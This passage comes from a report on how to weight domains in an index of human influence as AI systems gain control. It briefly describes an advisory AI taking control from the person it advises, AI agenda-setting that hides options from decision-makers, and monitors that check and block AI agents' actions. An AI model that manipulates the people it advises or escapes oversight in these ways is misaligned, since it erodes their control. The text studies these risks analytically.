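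Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects measures that depend on a prior over possible goals. The paper studies how an AI system that can only give advice might still take control from the person it advises. Oberman mainly criticizes POWER, a measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues that uses such a prior to average how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Critics argue that the conclusions researchers have drawn with POWER result from the choice of prior. Oberman adds that POWER confuses control with luck, because someone who receives good things whatever they do scores highly without controlling anything. People who live comfortably in an economy run by AI might be in this position.

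Oberman's paper calls Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metrics the closest to its own approach and doesn't criticise them for relying on a prior. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that all goals are equally likely, but for a fixed list of goals, an unweighted sum ranks situations exactly as a prior that gave every goal the same probability would.

An index maker can avoid a prior by ranking two situations only when one is at least as good as the other for every possible goal. But this leaves many pairs unranked, such as Oberman's example of a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, because each can do things the other can't. The three invented societies have the same problem. To get a single number, Oberman uses one person's original goals and measures how well that person can still achieve them. This works for one person and one adviser, but a society contains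 people with conflicting goals, so the index maker would again have to decide how much each goal counts.

The two approaches also differ on whether help from AI counts as human power. Heitzig and Potham measure what people can attain given how the AI system is likely to behave. Oberman measures what a person can guarantee whatever the AI system does. In Oberman's simplest example, a person wants to do a difficult task every day, and doing it is worth 1. If the person follows the AI system's advice 40% of the time, the guaranteed value is only 0.6, even if the system always recommends the difficult task, because it could stop doing so. In a country where a reliable AI-run economy supports everyone, people might have a lot of power by the first measure and little by the second. The second measure fits gradual disempowerment better, because people can later lose the support of a system that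 no longer depends on them.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux avoid goals altogether. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It concerns decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Their three metrics measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

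Suppose a board of three people and two AI systems decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. One consists only of people, six of two people and an AI system, and three of one person and both AI systems. The people can settle any question if they agree. If an AI system replaces one of them, the remaining two can settle nothing without an AI system's vote, while the three AI systems can settle everything if they agree. An index of the human share of seats would fall from 60% to 40%, although the power to decide without the other group has passed entirely from the people to the AI systems.

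AI systems can also weaken human control without having a vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that a system can shape which options people see, and that they wouldn't know what it had left out. If an AI system reduced 50 options to two before a board of five people voted, the board would look fully in control based on a count of votes alone. Moon and Boudreaux include this "agenda control" in their model, but measuring it in a real institution would require records of the options that never reached the board. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. As of June 2026, he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

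For a single board, the voting rule determines how much each member counts, so nobody has to choose weights. Combining many boards into one index is harder. If every decision counted equally, millions of choices about which song to play next would outweigh a decision to go to war. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. With minimums, someone still has to decide which areas are high-stakes and how high to set each minimum, but nobody has to decide how much human control over music would make up for losing control of an army.

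## How much the weights change the result

The choice of weights may have little effect on a ranking. If one society has more human influence than another in every domain, an expert panel, a public survey and a rule of equal weights will all rank it higher. The order depends on the weights only when each society leads in at least one domain. An index maker should therefore check how often different weights change the ranking before deciding whose to use. The answer also depends on the data, because a domain's effect on the ranking can differ greatly from its published weight.

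### Stated and effective weights

Suppose again that the economy and state scores correlate at 0.8 across many societies, and that culture correlates at 0.1 with each of them. An index maker standardises the scores and gives each domain a stated weight of one third. A domain's effective weight is how strongly the finished index moves with it. One measure of this is the squared correlation between the domain and the index.

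The sum of the three scores has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 5. The covariance of the economy with that sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9, and for culture it is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Then

squared correlation for the economy (and the state) = 1.9² / 5 = 0.72

squared correlation for culture = 1.2² / 5 = 0.29

A society's economy score predicts its place in the index fairly well, and much better than its culture score does, even though the index maker would truthfully report that all three domains have the same weight.

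*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the overall score is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications hardly count. Unequal variances have a similar effect. If the three measures are uncorrelated but publications vary seven times as much as the others, the squared correlation is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the other two.

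Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't equalise their variances. Among the three invented societies, the economy and state scores each range over 35 points, but the culture scores only range from 55 to 60, so culture has little effect on the order even with a third of the weight. Kasparian and Rolland found the same problem in the first Better Life Index. Scores for a topic with a single indicator covered the whole scale from 0 to 10, but averaging several indicators narrowed a topic's range, so the two kinds of topic had different effects on the result even when users rated them equally.

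Paruolo and colleagues examined six versions of published indices to see how far stated and effective weights differ. For each component, they estimated by what fraction the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if that component were the same everywhere. This measure equals the squared correlation between the component and the index when their relationship is a straight line, but it also works for curves.

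| Index | Stated weights | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy 33%, school enrolment 11% | 0.80 and 0.81 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Staff–student ratio 20%, employers' opinions 10% | 0.21 and 0.54 |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Five areas at 20% each | Rule of law 0.76, the others 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index, 2008 | Use of resources 29%, sustainable world 29% | 0.64 and 0.06 |

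In the 2009 Human Development Index, all four components correlated so strongly (between 0.70 and 0.81) that each ranked countries in much the same way, and researchers called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components were negatively correlated, so one of the two most heavily weighted components had almost no effect. Weights and effects can match, though, as in the 2010 Human Development Index, where three equally weighted components had nearly equal effects.

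### Choosing weights for their effect

An index maker could look for weights that produce the intended effects. In the example above, weights of 0.26 for the economy, 0.26 for the state and 0.47 for culture would give all three domains a squared correlation of 0.52.

Suppose the index maker wants the state to have twice the effect of the economy or of culture. The only weights that achieve this are −0.20 for the economy, 0.78 for the state and 0.41 for culture. The economy and state scores are so alike in these data that the index can follow the state much more closely than the economy only by subtracting the economy score. A society would then gain points when its people lost influence over the economy. Paruolo and colleagues made the same calculation for five of their six cases and found that only the Sustainable Society Index could achieve its makers' declared effects without negative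 weights.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) extended the search to curved relationships. One case was the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its makers gave reporting practices 40% of the weight and three other components 20% each. Producing effects in those proportions would require weights of 1.30 on reporting practices and −0.46 on safeguards. When the researchers ruled out negative weights, the best solution put almost all the weight on reporting practices. South Africa dropped 31 places and Algeria rose 18.

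The Good Country Index, which compares what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world, changed even more. Its peace and security component was negatively correlated with the other six, so giving all seven equal effects required a negative weight on peace. With only positive weights allowed, three components got little or no weight, Ireland fell from first place to 21st, and Sudan climbed 86 places. The method worked well only for an index of how much water European landscapes retain, whose indicators were weakly correlated. Its five indicators had equal effects once the weight of slope fell from 20% to 10%, the weight of groundwater rose from 20% to 29%, and other weights changed by smaller amounts.

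Becker and colleagues see such weights mainly as a way to learn which components have little influence or overlap with others, and don't recommend adopting them blindly. This caution seems right for human influence, because giving components equal effects is a different goal from setting acceptable trade-offs between them. With the weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, one point of culture makes up for 1.8 points of the economy, although nobody has judged this a fair exchange. Effective weights also describe differences among societies, not changes within one. If culture falls by 30 standardised points in a single society, an equally weighted index falls by ten, whatever the correlations elsewhere.

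An index maker who mainly wants to track a decline should therefore choose weights based on the trade-offs they imply between components. One who publishes a ranking should also report the effective weights, so that readers don't assume a component with a third of the weight has a third of the influence on the result.

### Drawing weights at random

A more direct way to find out how much the weights matter is to rank the societies under many random weightings and count how often each outcome occurs. The set of all possible weightings is called the weight space. For three domains it is a triangle, in which each corner puts all the weight on one domain and the centre gives each a third. The analyst can draw a random weighting by breaking a stick of length one at two random points and using the lengths of the three pieces as the weights. This method samples the triangle evenly.

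For Societies A, B and C, A comes first in 54.5% of cases, B in 41.7% and C in 3.8%. With only three domains, geometry gives the same answer without any random draws. A and C tie wherever

80w1 + 40w2 + 60w3 = 60w1 + 60w2 + 58w3

which is a straight line through the triangle. The other two pairs give two more lines, and each society's share is the area of the region where it leads.

These shares show the disagreement better than a single ranking does, but they need careful reading. C never comes last under any weighting, and it comes second in 96% of cases because its scores are so even. An analyst who counted only first places would mistake it for the clear loser.

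The 54.5% figure depends on drawing the weights uniformly, which is itself an assumption about weights, so it isn't the chance that A really has the most human influence. In three quarters of uniform draws, a single domain has more than half the weight, though few people who have thought about human influence would want that. The next table compares four ways of drawing the weights.

| How the analyst draws the weights | A first | B first | C first |
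|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over the weight space | **54.5%** | 41.7% | 3.8% |
| Each weight separately between 0 and 1, then scaled to add up to one | **54.8%** | 40.7% | 4.5% |
| Uniformly, with at least 20% for each domain | **59.0%** | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| Uniformly, with the state listed as two domains | 27.7% | **69.4%** | 2.9% |

The second method produces fewer lopsided weightings but almost the same shares. Splitting the state into courts and legislature reverses the result, just as it did with equal weights, because the state then gets half the weight on average.

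### Tests on the Better Life Index and the Technology Achievement Index

Kasparian and Rolland tested whether users of the Better Life Index, who choose the weights for its 11 topics, could put any country first. Twelve of the 34 countries in the 2011 data scored lower on every topic than some other country, so no weights could put them first. For each of the other 22, the researchers used linear programming to find the most favorable weights. Sixteen of them could come first.

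Most of those 16 countries needed very particular weights to come first. In more than 430 million random weightings, Canada came first in 47%, Australia in 39% and Sweden in 10%, while the other 13 together came first in about 4%. The United States led in only 0.6%, but with the weights that suited it best, its lead was larger than any other country could achieve. Of the 528 pairs of countries compared, 262 kept the same order under any weights, and only 33 were close to evenly split, with each country ahead in 40% to 60% of the weightings.

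Kasparian and Rolland conclude that the index contains a fairly rigid ranking, despite the OECD's promise that users decide. Their evidence is strong where no weights can reverse the order of two countries. The shares of first places are less reliable, because the researchers drew each topic's weight separately between 0 and 5 before scaling. With 11 topics, this usually produces nearly equal weights, and very few draws give any topic as much as a quarter of the total. A user who cared mostly about income or safety could easily give that topic more than a quarter.

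The rating scale restricted users further. The website accepted only whole-number ratings from 0 to 5, and when the researchers tried every combination, just ten countries could come first. Japan, which could lead with finely adjusted weights, ranked no higher than 12th.

Weights that people have chosen are a better guide to realistic disagreement. Saisana and Tarantola collected some for the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure of how well countries create and use technology. Two surveys of 22 people each produced 39 sets of weights for the index's eight indicators. The respondents, who all knew the purpose of the index, either divided points among the indicators or compared them in pairs. Their weights ranged from 3% to 44.5% for technology exports and from 0% to 42% for electricity use.

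The researchers then compared 50 countries under 2,000 random weightings. They kept each indicator's weight between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the survey answers, so the most unusual opinions had no effect. Sweden ranked above Norway every time. Sweden and the United States each ranked above the other about half the time, so their order depended mainly on the choice of weights.

Norway ranked fourth with equal weights, but seventh when the researchers ranked countries by their median score over all the weightings. South Korea moved into fourth place and beat Norway more than 80% of the time. The main reason was electricity use, which favoured Norway. It made up 12.5% of the total under equal weights, but most of the people surveyed gave it much less. Saisana and Tarantola suggest using such results to guide a panel's discussion. If the order of two countries depends mainly on two weights,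 the experts can concentrate on those instead of discussing all eight.

### When no weights can reverse the order

Society A dominates society B if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. A then ranks higher under any set of positive weights. But if B leads in even one domain, putting all the weight on that domain puts B ahead. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison fully robust when it holds for every possible weighting, and prove that this happens only when one case scores at least as high in every domain.

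Another advantage of dominance is that it holds under any change of scale that keeps each domain's scores in the same order. Changing the endpoints was enough to reorder Societies A, B and C, but it could never reverse a comparison based on dominance. People who disagree about what a point of culture stands for can still agree that a society with less influence in all three domains has less influence overall.

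Many comparisons that fall short of dominance are still fairly safe, so Foster and colleagues also measure how safe they are. They start from a chosen weighting, such as equal weights, and calculate

robustness = lead / (lead + largest gap the other way)

The lead is the difference between the two cases' index values under the chosen weights. The largest gap the other way is the largest margin by which the lower-ranked case is ahead in any one domain. The result is the largest share of the total weight that one can take proportionally from the original weights and reassign to any domains without reversing the order of the two cases.

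| Comparison | Lead | Largest gap the other way | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | none | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 (standard of living) | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 (health) | 14.3% |
| Society A over Society B | 1.7 | 35 (state) | 4.5% |

The first three rows come from the Human Development Index for 2004, on a scale from 0 to 1. Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada, but only Australia's lead is safe, so the size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will survive a change in weights. Society A's lead over B is very fragile, because B moves ahead if the index maker shifts more than 4.5% of the weight to the state, which raises the state's share from 33% to just over 36%.

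Across all 177 countries in the 2004 data, 69.7% of country pairs were fully robust, and about 92% had a robustness of at least 25%. Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 pairs were fully robust, and 20 had a robustness of at least 25%. The weights had little effect on whether a country ranked near the top or the bottom, but a large effect on the result newspapers report, which is which leading country came first.

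Health, education and income tend to rise together, which largely explains these figures. If three domains were completely unrelated, one society would dominate the other in only a quarter of pairs, because the two other domains would each have an even chance of agreeing with the first. With 11 unrelated topics, the figure would be about one pair in a thousand, far below the half that Kasparian and Rolland found. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the number of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. With two domains and no ties, tau is the share of pairs that have the same order in both domains minus the share that have opposite orders, so a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs have the same order in both.

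Nobody knows yet how strongly the domains of human influence correlate, so the high figure for human development may not apply to them. If losses spread from one system to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the domains should eventually decline together, and most comparisons would hold under any weights. But AI may take over much of the economy or culture well before it affects the state, and some governments may protect jobs while others protect courts. Societies would then have lopsided scores like those of A and B, and the weights would matter most in the years when a warning would be most useful.

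### One society over time

An index of human influence has to track each society over time as well as compare it with others. If all three domains fall, the index falls under every weighting, so no government can hide the loss by arguing for different weights. If some domains fall while the others stay level, the index can't rise under any weighting.

The weights matter when one domain improves. Suppose that a society starts with 70 in every domain. AI then takes over much of its economy, but a reform gives voters and officials slightly more control of the state, so the scores become 50 for the economy, 75 for the state and 70 for culture. The change in the index is

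−20w1 + 5w2

The index falls unless the state's weight is at least four times the economy's, the point at which the gain and the loss cancel out. With equal weights, the index drops from 70 to 65. When the weights are drawn uniformly at random, it drops in 80% of cases. The robustness of the drop is 50%, since five points is also the biggest gain in any domain. People with very different views could therefore agree that human influence has fallen, even if they could never agree on how to rank A and B.

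They might still disagree about how much it has fallen. With 60% of the weight on the economy and 10% on the state, the index loses 11.5 points. With 10% on the economy and 35% on the state, it loses a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from an error in the data. A government that wanted to play down the loss could use weights like these, without having to turn the loss into a gain.

Random draws and full robustness both include weightings that hardly anyone would defend. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that putting all the weight on one domain defeats the purpose of measuring several. They assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight, and test whether a comparison holds for all weights in between. Earlier studies had given too little guidance on which alternative weights to test, and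 the paper's main aim was to settle this. They apply the method to changes in countries' human development between 1980 and 2013.

A weighted sum reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of the permitted area, so only the corners need checking. If each of three domains must get between a sixth and a half of the weight, the six corners are the ways to assign weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The corner most favourable to the society above puts 1/2 on the state and 1/6 on the economy. The change is then −3.3 + 2.5 = −0.8, so the index falls under every permitted weighting. This result depends on the maximum of one half, because if people agreed only on the minimum of a sixth, the state could get two thirds of the weight, four times as much as the economy, and the index could stay level.

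Seth and McGillivray also allow different limits for different domains, or a rule that one domain must count at least as much as another. In the example, people only need to agree that the state shouldn't count four times as much as the economy. A panel might agree on that in an afternoon but could take months to agree on exact weights.

### Publishing only the comparisons that survive

Some people would conclude that an index maker should publish only those comparisons that hold under all reasonable weights. Readers would never see a ranking that a small change in the weights could reverse, and governments couldn't dismiss a bad result as somebody's opinion. But many pairs of societies would have no ranking. The table shows what an index maker could publish about Societies A, B, C and D (D scores 50 in every domain), and about the society whose economy score fell from 70 to 50.

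| Permitted weight of each domain | Pairs ranked, out of six | Change in the index over time |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1 (C above D) | Between −20 and +5 |
| From 1/6 to 1/2 | 3 (A, B and C above D) | Between −9.2 and −0.8 |
| From 30% to 40% | 3 (A, B and C above D) | Between −6.5 and −4 |
| Exactly 1/3 | 6 | −5 |

Without limits on the weights, the index maker could say only that C has more human influence than D. A and B both score well above D under equal weights, but D does better than each of them in one domain. Moderate limits put A, B and C all above D and confirm the fall over time. Narrower limits add nothing to the ranking. Even people who agreed to give every domain between 30% and 40% of the weight could not rank A, B and C against each other.

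Leaving those three unranked seems honest, since a ranking would depend on small differences in weights that nobody can justify precisely. But it leaves out the comparison many readers would care about most, between a society that has kept its workforce and one that has kept control of its government. With no limits on the weights, a government could also exploit the rule. A society with 100 for the economy and zero for everything else could never rank below C, because weights that counted only the economy would put it ahead, 100 to 60. Keeping each weight between a sixth and a half prevents this, since the lopsided society could then score at most 50, while C would always score at least 59.

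Limits are therefore useful, although whoever chooses them can influence the result, as with benefit-of-the-doubt weighting. Publishing results for several sets of limits side by side, as in the table, could reduce this danger. Readers could then see that the ranking of A over B holds only under exactly equal weights, while the fall over time holds under every set of limits except the widest.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, goes further and gives no overall score. Its Global State of Democracy Indices cover 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) describes 30 separate indices, most of them grouped under representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. International IDEA understands democracy as popular control and political equality, which countries can achieve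 through different institutions and to different degrees. Separate indices show where a country does well or badly, which a single "mash-up" score would hide. Most of the indices also come with estimates of uncertainty, so readers can judge whether a difference between two countries or two years is large enough to take seriously.

The same approach would have advantages for measuring human influence. A reader who saw 50 for the economy, 75 for the state and 70 for culture would know at once what had gone wrong, and a gain in one domain couldn't hide a loss in another. But a parliament that wanted to know whether people had lost influence overall would have to combine the scores itself. Some readers would simply average them, giving the domains equal weight without having thought about it.

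An index without an overall score still needs weights. International IDEA has to combine 155 indicators into its 30 indices. Where indicators move together closely enough to look like signs of one underlying quality, Skaaning and Hudson use statistical models that, like PCA, take the influence of each indicator from the data. For representation, they combine the right to vote and electoral competition using a formula they chose, because many countries now let every adult vote but hold elections with little real competition, so neither measure can stand in for the other. They acknowledge that such choices are "justifiable but not necessarily conclusive" and let users combine the data in other ways. An index of human influence that stopped at three domain scores would also need weights within each domain. For example, someone would have to decide how much labour's share of income counts compared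 with the spending that AI systems control.

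## Whether weights on kinds of human control are value judgments

Two people could want to give the state half the weight for different reasons. One believes that citizens who control their government can use laws and taxes to regain control of the economy later. The other thinks that self-government is worth more than influence over markets or music, whatever it leads to. If a historian showed that governments rarely regain control of an economy, the first person would lower the weight, but the second would have no reason to.

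A weight can therefore depend on how much control of a domain adds to people's power to steer the whole society or to recover what they have lost. It can also depend on a value judgment about how much that control is worth. The first is a causal question that evidence could in principle answer, so it matters how much of the weight depends on it.

### How far facts could fix the weights

The best case for basing the weights on facts starts with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that influence in one system can be used to change another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their economic power to shape government policy and public attitudes. If such effects are large and regular, control of one domain is partly a means of influencing others, and researchers can measure how well it works. A heart-risk score weights blood pressure by how much it adds to the risk, so doctors don't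 need patients to vote on the weight. Similarly, people who disagree about what makes a good society might all want to keep the power to change course, and could weight each domain by what it adds to that power.

Regression needed an outcome for the indicators to predict, and human influence had no agreed one. The causal approach uses people's later influence in all three domains as the outcome. Each row of the table shows, with invented numbers, how many points of influence people eventually gain in each domain from one more point today in the domain on the left.

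| One more point today in | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| State | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Culture | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

To find a domain's weight, the index maker multiplies each number in its row by what a point in that column is worth, adds the products, and scales the three totals to sum to one. The next table shows the weights under three opinions about what the points are worth, and what those weights give for Societies A and B.

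| What a point is worth | Weights (economy, state, culture) | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every domain | 0.28, 0.39, 0.33 | 57.8 | **60.0** |
| Twice as much in the economy | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | **60.0** | 58.7 |
| Twice as much in culture | 0.23, 0.35, 0.42 | 57.7 | **59.7** |

Under plain equal weights, A led B by 60 to 58.3. Someone who values every domain equally but accepts these causal effects would put B first, because control of the state has the largest effect on the other two domains. Someone who accepts the same effects but values the economy more would put A first again.

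The facts would matter more if one domain had overwhelming effects. For example, if one more point of control over the state eventually produced five points in every domain, the state would get about 84% of the weight under all three opinions. Nobody has shown that any domain is so powerful, but such a finding could settle the weights without a debate about values.

Filling in a real table would require decades of comparable scores for many countries, along with events that changed people's influence in one domain for reasons unrelated to the others. Oil discoveries come close, because geology doesn't depend on politics. For future research, Kulveit and colleagues suggest studying AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, which carry power from one system to another, and how systems affected each other in past technological transitions. But those transitions may be a poor guide, because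 the economy and the state depended on human work in all of them.

Some of the effects may also be negative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between systems do not by themselves protect human interests. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they see and hear, which could weaken their control over the government. The number that links the state to culture could therefore be positive in one country and negative in another.

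The effects also take different amounts of time. A new law can change how companies behave within a year. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, praises the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive. That constraint would disappear if AI did the work, but the results might take generations to appear. Control of the state might therefore have the largest effects over five years, and control of the economy over fifty. Which period an index maker should use depends on how much later generations should count, and data can't determine that.

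The index maker must also decide whether to report the influence people have now or the influence they can expect to keep. If control of the state helps people regain control of the economy, the economy score will rise when they do. An index that also gives the state extra weight in advance counts that gain twice. Causal weights therefore suit an index meant as a forecast, while an index of present influence needs only the judgments of worth.

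### Taylor's traffic lights

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare how free two countries are without first deciding which freedoms matter most. Charles Taylor argued in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) that nobody can. He was criticising the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference by other people, which seems to make freedom countable.

Taylor argued that a comparison of freedom has to rank the significance of what people are free to do. He imagined someone defending communist Albania as freer than Britain. Albania had abolished religion, but it had far fewer traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, mostly once a week, while traffic lights stop nearly everyone every day, so Britain restricts more acts if one simply counts them. Taylor expected his readers to find this defense absurd, and he thought the reason was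 obvious. Religion is central to how people understand their lives, and waiting at a junction is not.

The argument applies to human influence because, in a plain count of decisions, millions of song choices would outweigh a decision to go to war. To correct this, an index maker has to say that some decisions matter more than others.

Taylor also argued that people can be wrong about their own freedom. Someone with an irrational fear of public speaking may be unable to take up a career they badly want, although nobody is stopping them. If fears and habits can make people less free, a list of permitted actions isn't enough to measure freedom. Similarly, a person who has become dependent on an AI companion may hardly be able to see friends, even though they are allowed to. An index maker who agreed with Taylor would give more weight to indicators of dependence, and would have to judge which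 of people's wishes are really their own, which is much more controversial than ranking a war above a song.

### Carter's reply

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that overall freedom can be measured without ranking freedoms by importance. He argued that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that having options is good apart from the value of any particular option. One reason is that people don't know what they will want or discover later, so they benefit from having many options open. Carter objected that if a measure counts only the options someone considers important, it measures the value of those options and leaves freedom itself with no role.

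Carter considers the combinations of actions that a person could perform together or in sequence, and measures what share of them other people have left open. This changes the comparison of Albania and Britain, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a day has ten periods and that in each period a person can do one of four things, including worship and crossing the road. Without any restrictions, there are 4^10 possible days. A red light that prevents crossing in one period leaves 75% of them. A ban on worship in all ten periods leaves 0.75^10, or about 6%. The ban removes far more days, even for someone who would have worshipped only once, because Carter counts everything a restriction rules out, whereas Taylor's imaginary defender of Albania counted how often people run into it.

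Carter's argument gives an index maker a good reason to value a wide spread of human control. Nobody knows which decisions will become crucial as AI develops, so it would be risky to protect only those that look important now. *Measuring freedom, and its value*, a thesis at the London School of Economics, explains that if freedom is valuable in itself, having more is always better, other things being equal. If it matters only as a way to reach particular ends, more isn't necessarily better, and people could lose control of something unimportant without any real loss.

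But Carter's method fits individual freedom better than influence over a society. If AI systems ran the government well and left everyone alone, people could travel, paint and start businesses as they pleased, so they would have an enormous range of possible days but no say over the law. An index maker could try to include collective influence by counting how each decision affects other people's options. A declaration of war would then count for more than a choice of song, because it closes off many options for many people. But that calculation needs the same causal data as before. It would also give a city's decision to close a large car park more weight than its decision to close a small court, if closing the car park affected more possible days.

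Carter therefore shows that a measure can count options without ranking them, and that such a count is worth knowing. But the count doesn't necessarily measure human influence. Somebody still has to judge how much of what people value about influence comes from the range of options alone. Heitzig and Potham make a similar judgment when they treat all goals as equally important.

### Sen on public reasoning

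The economist Amartya Sen, who helped to create the Human Development Index, agreed with Taylor on the need to judge options by their value. He pointed out that a choice among three options one finds bad, awful and gruesome gives less freedom than a choice among three good ones. A parliament that may choose among three AI-drafted budgets, none of which its voters want, is in a similar position.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that anyone who combines different aspects of life makes value judgments, even when a formula hides them. He didn't conclude that philosophers should supply the weights, but that whoever uses them should state them openly so that the public can discuss and criticise them. He didn't expect complete agreement, but people who agree only on a range for each weight can still agree on some comparisons.

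Unlike averaging survey answers, discussion can change people's minds. If the two people at the start of this section had to explain why they wanted half the weight on the state, the first would make a claim about history that others could check, while the second would have to persuade people that self-government matters for its own sake. They would learn that they agreed less than their weights suggested. Public discussion would be most useful on the following disputes, where people may accept all the same facts about AI and still want different weights.

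### Taking part and getting good results

Some people value influence because it gets them what they want, while others also care about making the decisions themselves. Sen separated these two concerns in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with a story about a man who would like to spend Sunday at home. In one version he chooses to stay, and in another thugs force him to. He spends the day at home either way, but he is less free in the second version.

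An AI-run ministry that gave citizens exactly the policies they wanted would raise a similar question. Suppose the state score has two indicators: the share of decisions that people make themselves, where the country scores 30, and how closely policy follows public opinion, where it scores 90. An index maker who cares mainly about participation might put 80% of the weight on the first indicator, which gives a state score of 42. One who cares mainly about results might put 80% on the second, which gives 78. Because these weights apply within the state domain, the two could agree on how much the state matters and still get very different indices.

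Kulveit and colleagues give arguments both for judging human control by its results and for counting its loss as a harm even when living standards hold up. They say that a system is aligned with people to the degree that it satisfies what people want, which is a standard based on results. They also doubt that direct democracy would satisfy people's preferences better in the long run, since it could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. But they describe a future in which people stay as well off as they are now while losing the ability to direct economic resources, and they call that an enormous loss of human potential, even though a measure of present living standards would not show it.

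The evaluative dispute is easy to confuse with a factual one. Many people who say they care about taking part may really fear that good results won't last once nobody needs their consent. Convincing evidence that the results would last should make them willing to move weight from the first indicator to the second, but it would not change the weights chosen by people who value taking part for its own sake.

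### Delegating and losing control

A similar disagreement concerns work that people hand over to AI but could take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it, which could happen even in a prosperous society.

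An index maker who agreed would shift weight from indicators of how much AI does to indicators of how easily people could take over again. These might include the number of trained staff, the time they would need, and the cost of switching to another system. A ministry could test some of this by turning off an AI system for a week. Even with the results, someone would still have to decide how much a right that people never use should count.

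A tradition in political philosophy that Bales discusses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* supports the opposing view. In this tradition, one party can dominate another by being able to control it illegitimately, even if it never does. A ministry might rely on an AI system that has followed every instruction so far but that nobody could stop from ignoring one. People who see this as domination would give less weight to the system's good behaviour and more to whether officials could enforce a refusal.

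People who hold these two views could disagree about *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The post proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies use their computing power. The most striking result, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, "leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work but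 did none of it fully autonomously.

The next table shows how two readers could turn the same figures into a score for human influence. It treats "over 90%" as exactly 90%, and the points for each level are invented.

| Claude's role | Share of the work | Points if taking part matters most | Points if being able to take back control matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads, under human supervision | 26% | 0 | 80 |
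| Collaborates | 64% | 50 | 100 |
| Assists or has no role | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Overall score | | **42** | **95** |

The first reader notices that people have handed over the direction of a quarter of the work within six months, while the second notices that the company's staff still set the tasks and could take them back.

More facts would help the second reader in particular, because supervision matters little if nobody checks the agents' work. According to IT之家, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. This could suggest that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that most of the supervision is itself automated. Whether Anthropic could take the work back also depends on how far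 it would fall behind its competitors if it did.

Someone who judges by results would look instead at outcomes such as the speed of AI development. AP (2026) reported in November an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether this is a good result depends on whether faster AI development is good for people, which is also disputed.

Two weaknesses in the evidence affect every reading. First, Claude did the grading. It investigated how about 15,000 sampled tasks were done, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Second, some of the outside evidence is ambiguous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw but could not publish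 had several plausible interpretations. Better evidence about supervision could narrow the gap between 42 and 95, but about 60% of the gap exists because the two readers value the collaborative work differently.

### Uses of AI that add to people's power

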